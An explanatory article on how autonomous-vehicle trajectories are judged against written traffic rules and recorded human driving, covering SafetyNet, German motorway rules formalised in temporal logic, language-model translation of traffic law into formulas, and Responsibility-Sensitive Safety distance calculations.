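# Traffic rules and recorded driving as standards for autonomous vehicle trajectories, and where they fail

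## How a planned trajectory is judged

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck driven by software. US safety filings use the term automated driving system, or ADS, for the hardware and software together. Cameras, radar and laser scanners observe the road, other software predicts where nearby vehicles and people will move next, and a component called the planner works out a path for the vehicle. Engineers mostly judge whether that path is acceptable by using either traffic law and physics, written as conditions a computer can check, or recordings of how people drive.

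A trajectory is a path with times attached. It specifies where the vehicle will be, and how fast it will be moving, at each moment of the next few seconds. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), which describes a driving system that a Toyota subsidiary tested in San Francisco, gives a typical definition, a list of states at equal intervals. Each state contains the two coordinates of the rear axle, the heading, the speed, the forward acceleration, the curvature of the path and the jerk (the rate at which the acceleration changes). With a state every tenth of a second, a four-second plan would have forty states. Timing matters as much as position, because two trajectories can follow the same line through a junction and one can hit a crossing lorry while the other arrives after it has gone.

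Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes how the planner works at Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks. The planner proposes a broad set of candidate trajectories, excluding those that no truck could physically drive, and ranks them. The truck begins to follow the best one, and the planner proposes and ranks again as new sensor data arrive, many times per second. Any such ranking needs a specification, which is a stated standard for when one trajectory is acceptable or better than another.

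### Written rules and recorded driving

A rule-based specification consists of conditions, formulas or penalties that people write in advance. Its smallest parts are predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the scene that a program can compute. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) gives as examples that a pedestrian is on the road and that the vehicle's speed is below 30 miles per hour. Engineers combine predicates into rules, often with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within a given time. One rule in the survey, in plain English, is that at all times, if a pedestrian is on the road, the vehicle must slow down until the pedestrian reaches the sidewalk.

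A rule alone gives only a pass or a fail. To measure how badly a trajectory fails, engineers use a violation score, which is zero when the trajectory keeps the rule and grows with the breach. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h, and one trajectory runs at 54 for one second while another runs at 51 for ten seconds. If the score is the largest excess, they get 4 and 1. If the score adds up the excess second by second, they get 4 and 10, so the second is now worse. The speed limit does not determine which formula is right, so an engineer has to choose. Engineers also have to choose many of the numbers inside rules. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that it is hard to say which combinations of distance and approach speed would look dangerous to a pedestrian, and a program cannot check "keep clear of pedestrians" until someone specifies those combinations.

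A dataset-based specification judges a planned trajectory against recorded human driving or human ratings of driving. The simplest form compares the plan with a reference trajectory, the path a human driver took in a recorded scene. The displacement error is the distance between the two, either averaged over the plan or measured at its end. If the driver stopped two metres short of a crosswalk and the plan stops one metre short, the plan is off by a metre. Nobody has to write down why the driver stopped where she did, which is an advantage for much of driving. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, gives the example of a freeway lane change in which the gap is tight, the driver behind has slowed a little, perhaps to make room, and the exit is coming up. Urmson doubts that any simple set of logical statements could express the right answer, and Aurora's software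 learns this kind of judgement from expert drivers.

### In training, in testing and on the road

Developers apply specifications while designing or training the planner, while testing it, and on the road just before the vehicle executes a plan.

SafetyNet's planner is a neural network that learned from 300 hours of expert driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. Training adjusted the network to minimise the sum of three terms over every step of the trajectory: the distance between the planned position and heading and the human driver's, a penalty on curvature, and a penalty on jerk. The distance is a dataset-based specification, and the penalties are small written rules that favour smooth driving. Other developers train the planner in a simulator. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training the company's robotaxi software this way, with rewards or penalties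 for its actions.

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a model trained to copy expert demonstrations. It obeyed the UK Highway Code's safe-speed rule in every clear-weather and wet-road scene, but in only 43.6% of icy-road scenes. The researchers attributed the violations to the demonstrations, which did not always obey the rules. Further training guided by the written rules raised the icy-road figure to 100%. At the design stage, engineers can sometimes also prove that a controller obeys a rule under every behaviour their traffic model allows. According to Mehdipour and colleagues, most such proofs cover following another vehicle and keeping or changing lanes, because it is hard to write a suitable model of everything else on the road.

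In an open-loop test, a program scores the plan against a recording, and no vehicle drives it. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle drives its plans in a simulator, so if it drifts towards the kerb, it has to plan its next move from there. The two kinds of test can give very different results. In open-loop tests, SafetyNet's learned planner, without any rule check, stayed on average 0.11 metres from the human path one second ahead and 1.18 metres four seconds ahead. In closed-loop tests, the same planner had 91.5 collisions per 1,000 miles. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) uses "open-loop" slightly more broadly, for any simulation that replays recorded traffic that doesn't react to the vehicle. In Waymo's closed-loop simulator, the other cars react. The company also runs a separate AI model, the Critic, which checks simulated and real drives for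 unsafe or unlawful behaviour and for rough turns and braking.

A vehicle on the road has to check a trajectory before driving it. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) report in their survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, that many planning systems now compare each planned trajectory with formal rules and reject it, or hand over to a safety supervisor, if it would break one. This is harder than reviewing a finished drive, because a tester knows what the other cars did and the vehicle has only predictions. A vehicle moving at 50 km/h also needs another trajectory immediately if it rejects one, whereas a tester can just record a failure.

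### SafetyNet as an example

Vitelli and colleagues designed their system to meet this need for a replacement. Its learned planner proposes one trajectory, and a layer of hand-written checks tests it.

The layer first checks dynamic feasibility, meaning that acceleration, jerk, curvature and steering stay within bounds that the engineers obtained from tests with a real vehicle. It then checks for four traffic rule violations: running a stop sign, violating another's right of way, running a red light and leaving the drivable surface. These checks do not cover speed limits or solid lane lines. Finally, the layer checks for collisions by comparing each planned position with the predicted positions of other road users to find overlaps. It also checks the distance to other vehicles, the time left before a collision and the time gap to the vehicle ahead.

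If the trajectory passes, the vehicle drives it. If any check fails, the system generates simple trajectories aligned with the lane, which hold a speed, hold a distance or make an emergency stop, and puts them through the same checks. The vehicle then drives the passing candidate τᵢ that is closest to the rejected learned trajectory τ̄, as measured by the overall distance ‖τ̄ − τᵢ‖. A learned plan that cuts a corner and clips the edge of the road therefore tends to be replaced by a similar turn along the lane. Corner-cutting was a common fault of the network, which also tended to treat large vehicles such as buses as if they were the size of cars.

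The team tested the system in closed loop on 80 hours of driving not used in training. The simulated road users could change speed to avoid a crash but stayed on their recorded paths.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Learned planner alone | With the rule-based layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 |

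Collisions fell by about 95%, but one still occurred about every 217 miles, on a broad definition that includes coming within five centimetres of a road edge or an obstacle. The written rules improved the vehicle's results on written measures but also made it passive more often, which the test defined as being behind the recorded human driver's position and more than 5 metres per second slower. Vitelli and colleagues accept this as a necessary trade-off.

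They also describe the system as offering safety guarantees, which is a stronger claim than their results support. In one simulated failure, the last acceptable plan had taken the vehicle close to the dividing line, which none of the checks prohibited. An oncoming car then suddenly changed speed, and no fallback trajectory could restore a comfortable gap. The check was limited by how well the system predicted the other car and by what the engineers had thought to test. The system later drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with human safety drivers on board, and the rule-based layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. The drive was a useful demonstration that the system works on real streets, but it could not confirm the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, because at that rate one would expect fewer than one collision in 150 miles.

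SafetyNet is an early, small design, and current systems combine learning and checking on a far larger scale. Waymo runs a separate onboard AI layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. NVIDIA's driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end learned system with a parallel "classical safety stack". Developers rely on separate checks to different degrees. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president, who is not a neutral party, criticises competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems.

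### Legal, safe, and what a competent driver would do

SafetyNet uses a four-item list to check whether a trajectory is legal and a collision check to test whether it is safe. Its training on expert drivers makes the trajectory more like what a competent person would do. People often treat these standards as the same, but a trajectory can meet one and fail another.

A driver can obey the law and still kill someone. In September 1899 a car struck Henry Bliss as he got off a streetcar in New York, and he became the first person to die in a car crash in the United States. A parked truck had forced the car unusually close to the streetcar. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) cites the case because the driver had broken no traffic law; the city had no traffic code until 1903. One could argue that a careful driver would have expected passengers to step out and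 slowed down before entering the gap, but no statute required this.

The law also allows for the opposite case, where the safer trajectory is unlawful. California requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles comply with the vehicle code "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. Engineers' terminology adds to the confusion, because in formal methods a "safety specification" is any rule of the form "this never happens". Mehdipour and colleagues warn that "stay in lane for all times" is such a specification, although changing lanes is often safe.

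A planner that treats the road as free space with obstacles in it can avoid every collision and still break the law. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 autonomous driving systems with an onboard compliance monitor at a Chinese competition, on real roads with virtual traffic. They found that 85% of the systems crossed or straddled lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at crosswalks. They had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so these rates are weak evidence of how the systems behave in ordinary driving. They conclude that planners need to distinguish what is physically feasible from what is legally permissible.

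The competent driver is the hardest of these standards to define because the term has two meanings. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues distinguish empirical expectations, about what drivers will do, from normative ones, about what they ought to do. A recording is direct evidence only for empirical expectations. At one Chinese intersection in the drone recordings of *SinD 2.0* (2026), 18.06% of motor vehicles counted as running a red light, and at another 52.86% crossed a solid line on the approach. Those sites are extreme, but in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, Kurenkov, Marvi and Schmidt (2024) also found undesirable human behaviour, along with measurement noise, in datasets commonly used to train and test prediction software. They recommend filtering some of these datasets heavily. Urmson mentions a more ordinary example, that drivers commonly roll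 through stop signs.

Strict obedience to traffic rules can also cause problems. Manas and colleagues imagine a vehicle that never nudges forward at a four-way stop and so might wait forever, because human drivers expect some assertiveness. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, divide compliance into legal rules and behavioural norms such as courtesy and predictability, and argue that a vehicle that follows the rules but violates the norms creates hazards for the people around it. If they are right, a human-like trajectory is sometimes safer, which is a reason to keep human driving in the standard even when some of it is illegal.

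### Novel situations

A novel situation is a scene that the traffic rules do not provide for, or one that is absent or rare in the recorded driving data. It causes different problems for rules than for recorded driving as a specification.

When the standard is a written rule, the program usually still returns a verdict because each predicate comes out true or false, but the people who wrote the rule never considered that verdict and might not endorse it. In other scenes a predicate loses its meaning. Bagnell notes that an instruction not to depart the roadway works only where the software has a meaningful notion of "roadway". Rules that are sensible individually can also conflict. Manas and colleagues ask how anyone could guarantee a vehicle's behaviour in a rare scene where several obscure rules interact, since the number of combinations soon exceeds what formal checking can cover.

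Gaps in a dataset are a matter of degree and are harder to spot than gaps in a list of rules. Engineers can read the rules and notice that none covers floodwater, but nobody can check hundreds of hours of driving in the same way. A network trained on those recordings also produces a trajectory for any scene, familiar or not. Bagnell observes that expert demonstrations of a rare event may not exist, and that those that do may be wrong because the expert had never met the situation before. Aurora therefore writes explicit rules for some very rare events, such as wrong-way traffic on an interstate, and has people label simulated scenes where demonstrations are missing or uninformative.

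A scene that is new to one standard can be routine for the other. Few recordings contain a car driving the wrong way down an interstate, but an engineer can write a rule for it in advance. Drivers get cut off every day, so any large recording will show how they respond, but Urmson points out that the traffic code doesn't specify how quickly they should slow down.

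## German motorway rules written as logical formulas

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020), from the Technical University of Munich, turns nine German motorway rules into formulas that can check trajectories from any planner. One of the formulas' 24 settings is how long a driver who gets cut off has to restore a safe gap. The German traffic code does not specify this time, but a program that checks trajectories needs a figure, so the team chose three seconds.

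The team argues that traffic law is vague because courts have to judge cases with little evidence of what happened. An autonomous vehicle records the scene around it, so a program can apply a more exact rule than a court could. This is true of facts such as the gap in metres, but a recording cannot determine how many metres make a gap legally "sufficient".

The team worked in four steps. They first extracted each rule from the German Road Traffic Regulation (*Straßenverkehrsordnung*, or StVO), the Vienna Convention on which many countries base their traffic law, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They then restated the rule precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it, and split it if it covered more than one case. Section 4(1) of the StVO, for example, covers both how closely a driver may follow and when a driver may brake, so they split it into two rules. Third, they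 defined the predicates, and fourth, they combined them into a formula with the same meaning as the restated rule.

### "Always", "eventually" and "once"

The formulas are written in metric temporal logic. Each formula applies to a trace, which is a finite series of moments, and every predicate is either true or false at each moment. G ("always") means that a statement holds at every moment until the trace ends, F ("eventually") that it holds at some later moment, O ("once") that it held at some earlier moment, and P that it held at the previous moment. The logic is called "metric" because an operator can have a time window, so O[0,3] means "at some point in the last three seconds".

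These operators are more literal than the English words. One of the nine rules forbids a vehicle from moving into the right-hand lane when another vehicle ahead is about to join from an access ramp. The formula expresses "about to join" as "eventually on the main carriageway", with no time limit except the end of the trace. This is reasonable for a clip of a few seconds, but in a ten-minute recording, a driver who moved back to the right long after the other car had joined would also break the rule. A vehicle on the road also cannot evaluate "eventually" without predicting what the other driver will do.

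### The safe-distance rule

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020), a parallel study from another Munich institute, gives the safe-distance provision in Section 4(1) in English. A driver must "as a rule" keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly slows down or stops. The sentence contains no number and does not mention cut-ins.

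In Maierhofer and colleagues' restatement, which they label R_G1, the autonomous vehicle (the "ego" vehicle) must keep a distance that avoids a collision with every vehicle ahead in its lane, even if one or several of them suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too small, the ego vehicle must restore it within a set time after the cut-in began. The rule needs four predicates:

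- Two vehicles are in the same lane if they occupy at least one lane in common.
- Another vehicle is in front if its rear bumper is ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper.
- It is cutting in if it occupies more than one lane, overlaps the ego vehicle's lane and points towards it.
- The ego vehicle keeps a safe distance if the gap is larger than a value calculated from both speeds, both vehicles' braking and a reaction time.

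With *o* for the other vehicle, ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and ⇒ for "implies", the formula is:

```
G( in_same_lane(ego, o) ∧ in_front_of(ego, o)
   ∧ ¬O[0,3]( cut_in(o, ego) ∧ P(¬cut_in(o, ego)) )
   ⇒ keeps_safe_distance(ego, o) )
```

The formula requires the ego vehicle to keep a safe distance from *o* whenever *o* is ahead in the ego vehicle's lane and did not begin to cut in during the last three seconds. The middle line identifies the start of a cut-in, when the predicate is true and was false a moment earlier. The three-second grace period therefore begins when the other car first crosses into the lane. If the lane change takes three seconds, the grace period and the lane change end together.

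Suppose a car begins to cut in at second 0, leaving too small a gap, and the ego vehicle drops back until the gap is safe again at second 4.

| Time | Cut-in began in the last 3 s | Gap is safe | Condition inside "always" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | yes | no | true |
| 1.5 s | yes | no | true |
| 3 s | yes | no | true |
| 3.5 s | no | no | **false** |
| 4 s | no | yes | true |

The grace period allows the small gap until second 3. The gap stays too small until second 4, so the ego vehicle breaks the rule for one second.

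A program that samples the scene once a second would miss this breach, because the grace period still applies at second 3 and the gap is safe at second 4. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote Chinese traffic rules in the same logic. In *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, they point out that a checker can also miss speeding between two samples, and they describe the sampling interval as a compromise between precision and computing time.

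"Always" also means that one false moment makes the formula false for the whole trajectory, so a vehicle that tailgated for a minute would get the same result as the one in the table. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that yes-or-no rules leave no room for reasonable deviations, such as briefly exceeding the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. A common remedy is a robustness measure, which scores how badly a trajectory breaks a rule or how comfortably it keeps it. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) derives numerical metrics from temporal-logic rules in this way, but does not push vehicles to maximise their margin, so they can pursue their own goals once they are within the law. Robustness measures the size of a breach but ignores the reason for it, so driving 5 km/h over the limit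 gets the same score with or without an obstacle, unless someone writes an exception or ranks the rules.

### The emergency corridor

German law requires drivers in a traffic jam to leave a corridor for police and ambulances. According to the Federal Ministry of Transport, this duty under Section 11(2) of the StVO applies on motorways, and on other roads outside built-up areas, with at least two lanes in one direction. It begins as soon as vehicles move at walking pace or stop. Drivers must leave the gap between the far-left lane and the lane next to it. Those who don't face a fine of 200 to 320 euros and a one-month driving ban.

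Maierhofer and colleagues' version, R_I4, uses nine predicates, all of them about the ego vehicle (∨ means "or"):

```
G( in_congestion ∨ in_slow_moving_traffic ⇒
   ( broad_enough ⇒ ¬on_shoulder
       ∧ (leftmost_lane ⇒ drives_leftmost ∧ single_lane)
       ∧ (¬leftmost_lane ⇒ drives_rightmost) )
   ∧ ( ¬broad_enough ⇒
       drives_rightmost ∧ rightmost_lane ∧ single_lane ) )
```

On a wide enough road, vehicles in the left lane keep left, all others keep right, and none use the shoulder. On a narrow road, all vehicles move into the rightmost lane and may use the shoulder.

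The predicates add definitions, some of which depart from the law. "Slow-moving traffic" means at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane at 30 km/h or less, which is much faster than walking pace, so the formula can require a corridor before the law does. The first three vehicles in each lane never have three vehicles ahead of them, so the formula does not require them to make room, although an ambulance heading to a crash at the front of the jam must pass them too. "Drives leftmost" means within 10 centimetres of the left edge of the lane, or within 75 centimetres of a vehicle to the left. A driver who stops 30 centimetres from the edge may leave plenty of room for an ambulance and still violate the formula.

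The branches also make the rule harder to amend. A driver who leaves the left lane in slow traffic to reach an exit briefly occupies two lanes, which breaks the single-lane condition. An engineer could add "unless changing lanes" to the opening condition, but that would suspend the whole rule during a lane change, including the ban on using the shoulder. To keep the ban, the engineer would have to write the exception into each branch it affects and recheck each one. Adding another exception, such as for a driver whom a police officer waves through, would mean repeating this work and deciding what happens when both exceptions apply.

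### Human drivers and the formulas

Maierhofer and colleagues tested the formulas on more than 2,500 vehicles from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each trajectory lasts several seconds. The recordings contain no access ramps, so the team left out the rule about joining vehicles.

| Rule | Share of vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|
| R_G1: keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| R_G2: do not brake hard without reason | 94.93% |
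| R_G3: keep to the maximum speed | 77.92% |
| R_G4: do not impede the traffic flow | 99.79% |
| R_I1: do not stop | 100% |
| R_I2: do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
| R_I3: do not turn round or reverse | 100% |
| R_I4: form an emergency corridor | 100% |
| All eight rules | 36.56% |

The three perfect scores are weak evidence because no vehicle in the recordings stopped, turned round or had to form a corridor, and an "if–then" formula counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. The team rightly concludes only that these rules raised no false alarms. The recordings don't test whether R_I4 would catch drivers who block a corridor.

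Nearly two thirds of the vehicles (63.4%) broke at least one rule. The failure rates for the individual rules add up to 65.3%, so fewer than 2% of vehicles can have broken more than one. Most of the failures concerned distance or speed. The safe-distance test was lenient towards human drivers because it assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits a computer. If both vehicles travel at 108 km/h, the team's settings require a gap of about 11 metres. A reaction time of one second would require about 32 metres, and more drivers would have failed.

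Esterle and colleagues used the one-second figure when they checked recordings of two merging areas, one in Germany and one in China, against German rules for dual carriageways. The rules were written in linear temporal logic, which has similar operators but no time windows. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead for about 8% of the time at the German site and about 4% at the Chinese one. At both sites, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. About 1% of vehicles at the German site and more than 2% at the Chinese one did not merge in turn where a lane ended. Because the rules were German, the Chinese figures are not evidence that drivers there broke Chinese law.

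The 8% is not directly comparable with Maierhofer and colleagues' 37%, because Esterle and colleagues measured the share of time in violation, whereas Maierhofer and colleagues counted a vehicle as failing if it was too close at any moment. Esterle and colleagues also found many more distance violations than an earlier study had, which they attribute to including a reaction time. Settings like this strongly affect how law-abiding human drivers appear to be.

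Esterle and colleagues also adjusted the predicates after seeing how human drivers in the recordings scored, and they note that a violation rate close to 100% would probably point to an error in the formula. This is sensible debugging, but it means that recorded driving helped shape a standard that is supposed to come from the law.

### Vague words, fixed numbers

Neither the StVO nor the Vienna Convention defines overtaking. Some researchers had taken it to mean changing lanes, passing and returning, but Esterle and colleagues followed German court rulings under which passing alone is enough. The law also requires an overtaking driver to be "substantially" faster than the vehicle being passed. A court had set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h, and Esterle and colleagues applied it to cars because they had no better figure. Drivers need not keep right when traffic is dense enough,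 but Esterle and colleagues found no density figure that an autonomous vehicle could use. In their tests, they counted traffic around a vehicle as dense if at least eight others were within 20 metres.

Because the threshold is fixed, a car overtaking a truck breaks the rule if it is 9.9 km/h faster than the truck but not if it is 10.1 km/h faster, although no court would see much difference. The threshold also stays the same in rain or on a steep hill, which a judge might take into account. Some of Maierhofer and colleagues' settings, such as the 80 km/h limit for trucks, come from the law. Others, such as the three-second grace period, are engineering choices, and the formula does not show which are which.

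Esterle and colleagues also found a contradiction that cannot be resolved by choosing a number. Traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has the right of way. Under the zip rule, where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let others in one at a time. The StVO does not make the zip rule an exception to the right of way, so where both apply, the joining driver and the drivers in the next lane must each give way to the other. Courts often divide the blame for accidents during such merges. Esterle and colleagues recommend that legislators clarify the rule, because engineers cannot resolve a conflict in the law by translating it into formulas.

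### Assumptions about the road

Maierhofer and colleagues assume a road with no intersections, a physical barrier between the two directions of travel, and traffic in neighbouring lanes that always goes the same way. Most motorways fit this description most of the time, but not when roadworks put both directions on one carriageway. The formulas do not check whether these assumptions hold.

The verdict also depends on a map, which divides the road into short segments with a width, line markings and a speed limit. Predicates such as "leftmost lane" refer to those segments. If a road crew repaints the lines, a program with the old map will check the vehicle against lanes that no longer exist. Other predicates depend on what the vehicle perceives. In the tests on recordings, the program had the position of every vehicle, whereas a car on the road has to estimate this from its sensors. Wan and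 colleagues warn that errors in perception make the verdict less accurate. The program works out the predicates first and evaluates the formula as if they were correct, so the logic does not catch these errors.

Exceptions must also be listed in advance. R_I2 forbids driving faster than a vehicle to the left, except when passing a queue or slow traffic, when a broad lane marking separates the two vehicles, or on an access ramp. A single car broken down in the left lane is not a queue, so passing it on the right at any speed breaks R_I2. Stopping instead breaks R_I1, because there is no congestion and no stationary vehicle directly ahead. Yet such breakdowns are fairly ordinary, and a human driver would slow down a little and drive by.

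### Extending, checking and drafting the formulas

Defenders of the approach reply that an engineer who finds such a gap can add a clause. Maierhofer and colleagues designed their predicates for reuse, and Manas and colleagues report that Maierhofer's team later covered urban intersections, with right-of-way rules and traffic lights. Other systems can also use the rules. *SanDRA* (2025), a method for vehicles in which a large language model makes driving decisions, includes R_G1 from the 2020 set in a formal check of each proposed action. It uses this check rather than simply putting the rules in the model's instructions because the model might misinterpret them.

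In *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Manas and Paschke (2023) first write a formula that requires a vehicle at a red light to stop before the line. German law also requires drivers to make way for an ambulance, so they use "or" to add an exception. The vehicle must now either stop before the line, or have a priority vehicle behind it and cross. They point out that changing a formula takes far fewer resources than retraining a neural network.

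Manas and Paschke's example formula has two faults. The law requires the driver to make way for the ambulance, but the "or" in the formula only permits it, so a car that stays put and blocks the ambulance still satisfies the formula, even though Manas and Paschke treat that scene as a violation. They also define "behind" with a threshold of one metre, so an ambulance three metres back would not trigger the exception. Both faults are easy to repair once someone notices them.

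Wan and colleagues look for such faults automatically. One of their rules forbids a driver to change lanes twice in a row in the same direction within ten seconds. A plausible first formula requires that a vehicle moving left has not moved left in the last ten seconds. To test it, they also described the rule as a diagram of states and permitted moves, and had a program compare the two in every possible sequence of events up to a time limit. The two disagreed when a driver moved left, then right, then left again. This violates the formula, although the driver has not made two consecutive changes in the same direction. The corrected formula agreed with the diagram in all of more than 16 million states. The method is thorough, but it cannot detect a misreading of the law that people build into both the formula and the diagram.

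Writing formulas by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use large language models to draft them. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes an early system, TR2MTL, that converts rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic. Newer work focuses on checking whether a draft matches the law's meaning, which is difficult when there is no correct formula to compare it with.

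*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) has four model-based generators translate sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words, into formulas, and then compares the drafts. All four drafts had the same meaning for only 25% of the sections, compared with 86.7% for a standard set of short instructions. The software finds specific sequences of events that one draft allows and another forbids, checks each against the legal text and sends the result back to the models for another attempt. Of the 106 laws reviewed, 89 ended up with formulas that met a necessary but not sufficient condition for being correct. The sequences of events are useful because a lawyer who cannot read temporal logic can still say whether the driver in one broke the law.

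In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate a rule into a logic without temporal operators, back into English and into logic again, then have a solver check whether the two formulas are equivalent. Of 150 Texas traffic rules, 44.7% passed at first with the model Claude Opus 4.6 and 61.3% with GPT-5.2. When the software located and repaired the faulty step, the figures rose to 85.3% and 82.7%. One remaining problem was that an exception, a clause that suspends a duty, could come back from the English version with its meaning reversed. The check also misses any condition that the first translation drops, since the English version then lacks it too and the two formulas match. Amrollahi and colleagues advise against using the output in autonomous systems without expert review.

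In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 20 rules that German courts had derived from one road marking, the solid white line. One rule forbids drivers to cross the line to turn left, another lets properly stowed cargo stick out over it in some circumstances, and another allows drivers to cross it "only in exceptional cases". Using a four-stage prompt, the model translated 15 of the 20 correctly into Prolog, a logic programming language. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and current models would probably do better on the other five. But the researchers also found faults that a better model would not necessarily fix. GPT-4.1 captured many exceptions but did not consistently establish which rule should take precedence in a conflict. When a rule used a vague term such as "reasonable distance", the model tended to write a predicate called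 `safe_distance` and leave the distance undefined.

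## Safe-distance formulas in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and UN Regulation 157

Rule R_G1 for German motorways relies on a calculated safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, built a whole safety standard on this kind of calculation in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They named it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). UN Regulation 157, which sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping on motorways, uses similar arithmetic to determine which crashes a competent human driver would have avoided. Both are rule-based specifications whose results depend on a few numbers that people have to choose.

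No vehicle can rule out every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot escape if the cars beside it swerve into it. With Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a vehicle that never causes a crash. They present RSS as a mathematical reading of the duty of care, the tort-law principle that people must take reasonable care when doing something that could harm others. A driver who planned for the worst conceivable behaviour by everyone else could not drive at all, so drivers assume a reasonable worst case. RSS expresses those assumptions as numbers.

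### Five rules and a proper response

The model formalises five rules that most drivers would recognise:

1. Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way if others fail to give it.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever this is possible without causing another.

Under the third rule, a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop.

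For two vehicles on the same road, RSS defines a safe distance along the road and a safe distance sideways. A situation is dangerous only when the vehicles are closer than both safe distances. Each vehicle must then make a "proper response", which depends on which distance became too small last. If one vehicle has been closing on another from behind, the rear vehicle must brake. If two vehicles are side by side and one drifts towards the other, the drifting vehicle must stop moving sideways. If it continues and they collide, it is responsible under RSS.

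Under the fifth rule, the other vehicle must still brake or steer to avoid a crash if it can do so without failing in its proper response to anyone else. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Mobileye's own account, gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in the vehicle's path. The vehicle must swerve into the next lane if that lane is free, even if this breaks a rule about lane lines.

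### The minimum following distance

Suppose the vehicle in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The vehicle behind takes a moment to react, may even be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes to a stop. The formula for the gap it needs has six inputs:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles.
- ρ is the rear vehicle's reaction time.
- a is the most the rear vehicle will accelerate during that time.
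- b_min is the least it will brake afterwards.
- b_max is the most the front vehicle will brake.

The front vehicle needs v_f²/(2·b_max) metres to stop. During the reaction time, the rear vehicle covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² metres and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ. It then needs another (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) metres to stop. The minimum gap is the rear vehicle's total minus the front vehicle's, and never less than zero:

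```
d_min = max( 0,  v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max) )
```

Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the derivation assumes the front vehicle brakes harder than the rear one. Once the rear vehicle is faster, it stays faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Let both vehicles travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

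| Distance in metres | b_min = 4 m/s² | b_min = 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear vehicle, while reacting | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Rear vehicle, while braking | 87.8 | 58.5 |
| Front vehicle, while braking | −39.1 | −39.1 |
| Minimum gap | **61.6** | **32.3** |

Raising the assumed value of b_min from 4 to 6 nearly halves the gap. The gap is the difference between two long stopping distances, so a moderate change in either one changes it a lot. With b_min at 4, a reaction time of one second would raise the gap to 85.4 metres. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an academic introduction that shares its title with Mobileye's page, quotes another set of values, with a 0.3-second reaction time and an acceleration of 2 m/s², which give a gap of about 50 metres.

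Assuming a b_min of 6 m/s² shortens the required gap, but it also commits the vehicle to braking at least that hard whenever the gap becomes unsafe and the reaction time has passed. Regulation 157 treats a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid it, so this vehicle would respond to every unsafe gap with what the regulation regards as emergency braking.

### Where the no-collision proof holds

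Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every vehicle on a multi-lane road always gives the proper response, no two will collide. Two vehicles cannot collide without first being in a dangerous situation. From the moment the danger begins, the proper response brings them, without a collision, to a state where they are either a safe distance apart or no longer approaching each other. The same argument applies to every later dangerous situation. They also prove a narrower result that requires only one driver to comply. A vehicle that responds properly will not hit the vehicle ahead, provided the vehicle ahead does not reverse or brake harder than b_max.

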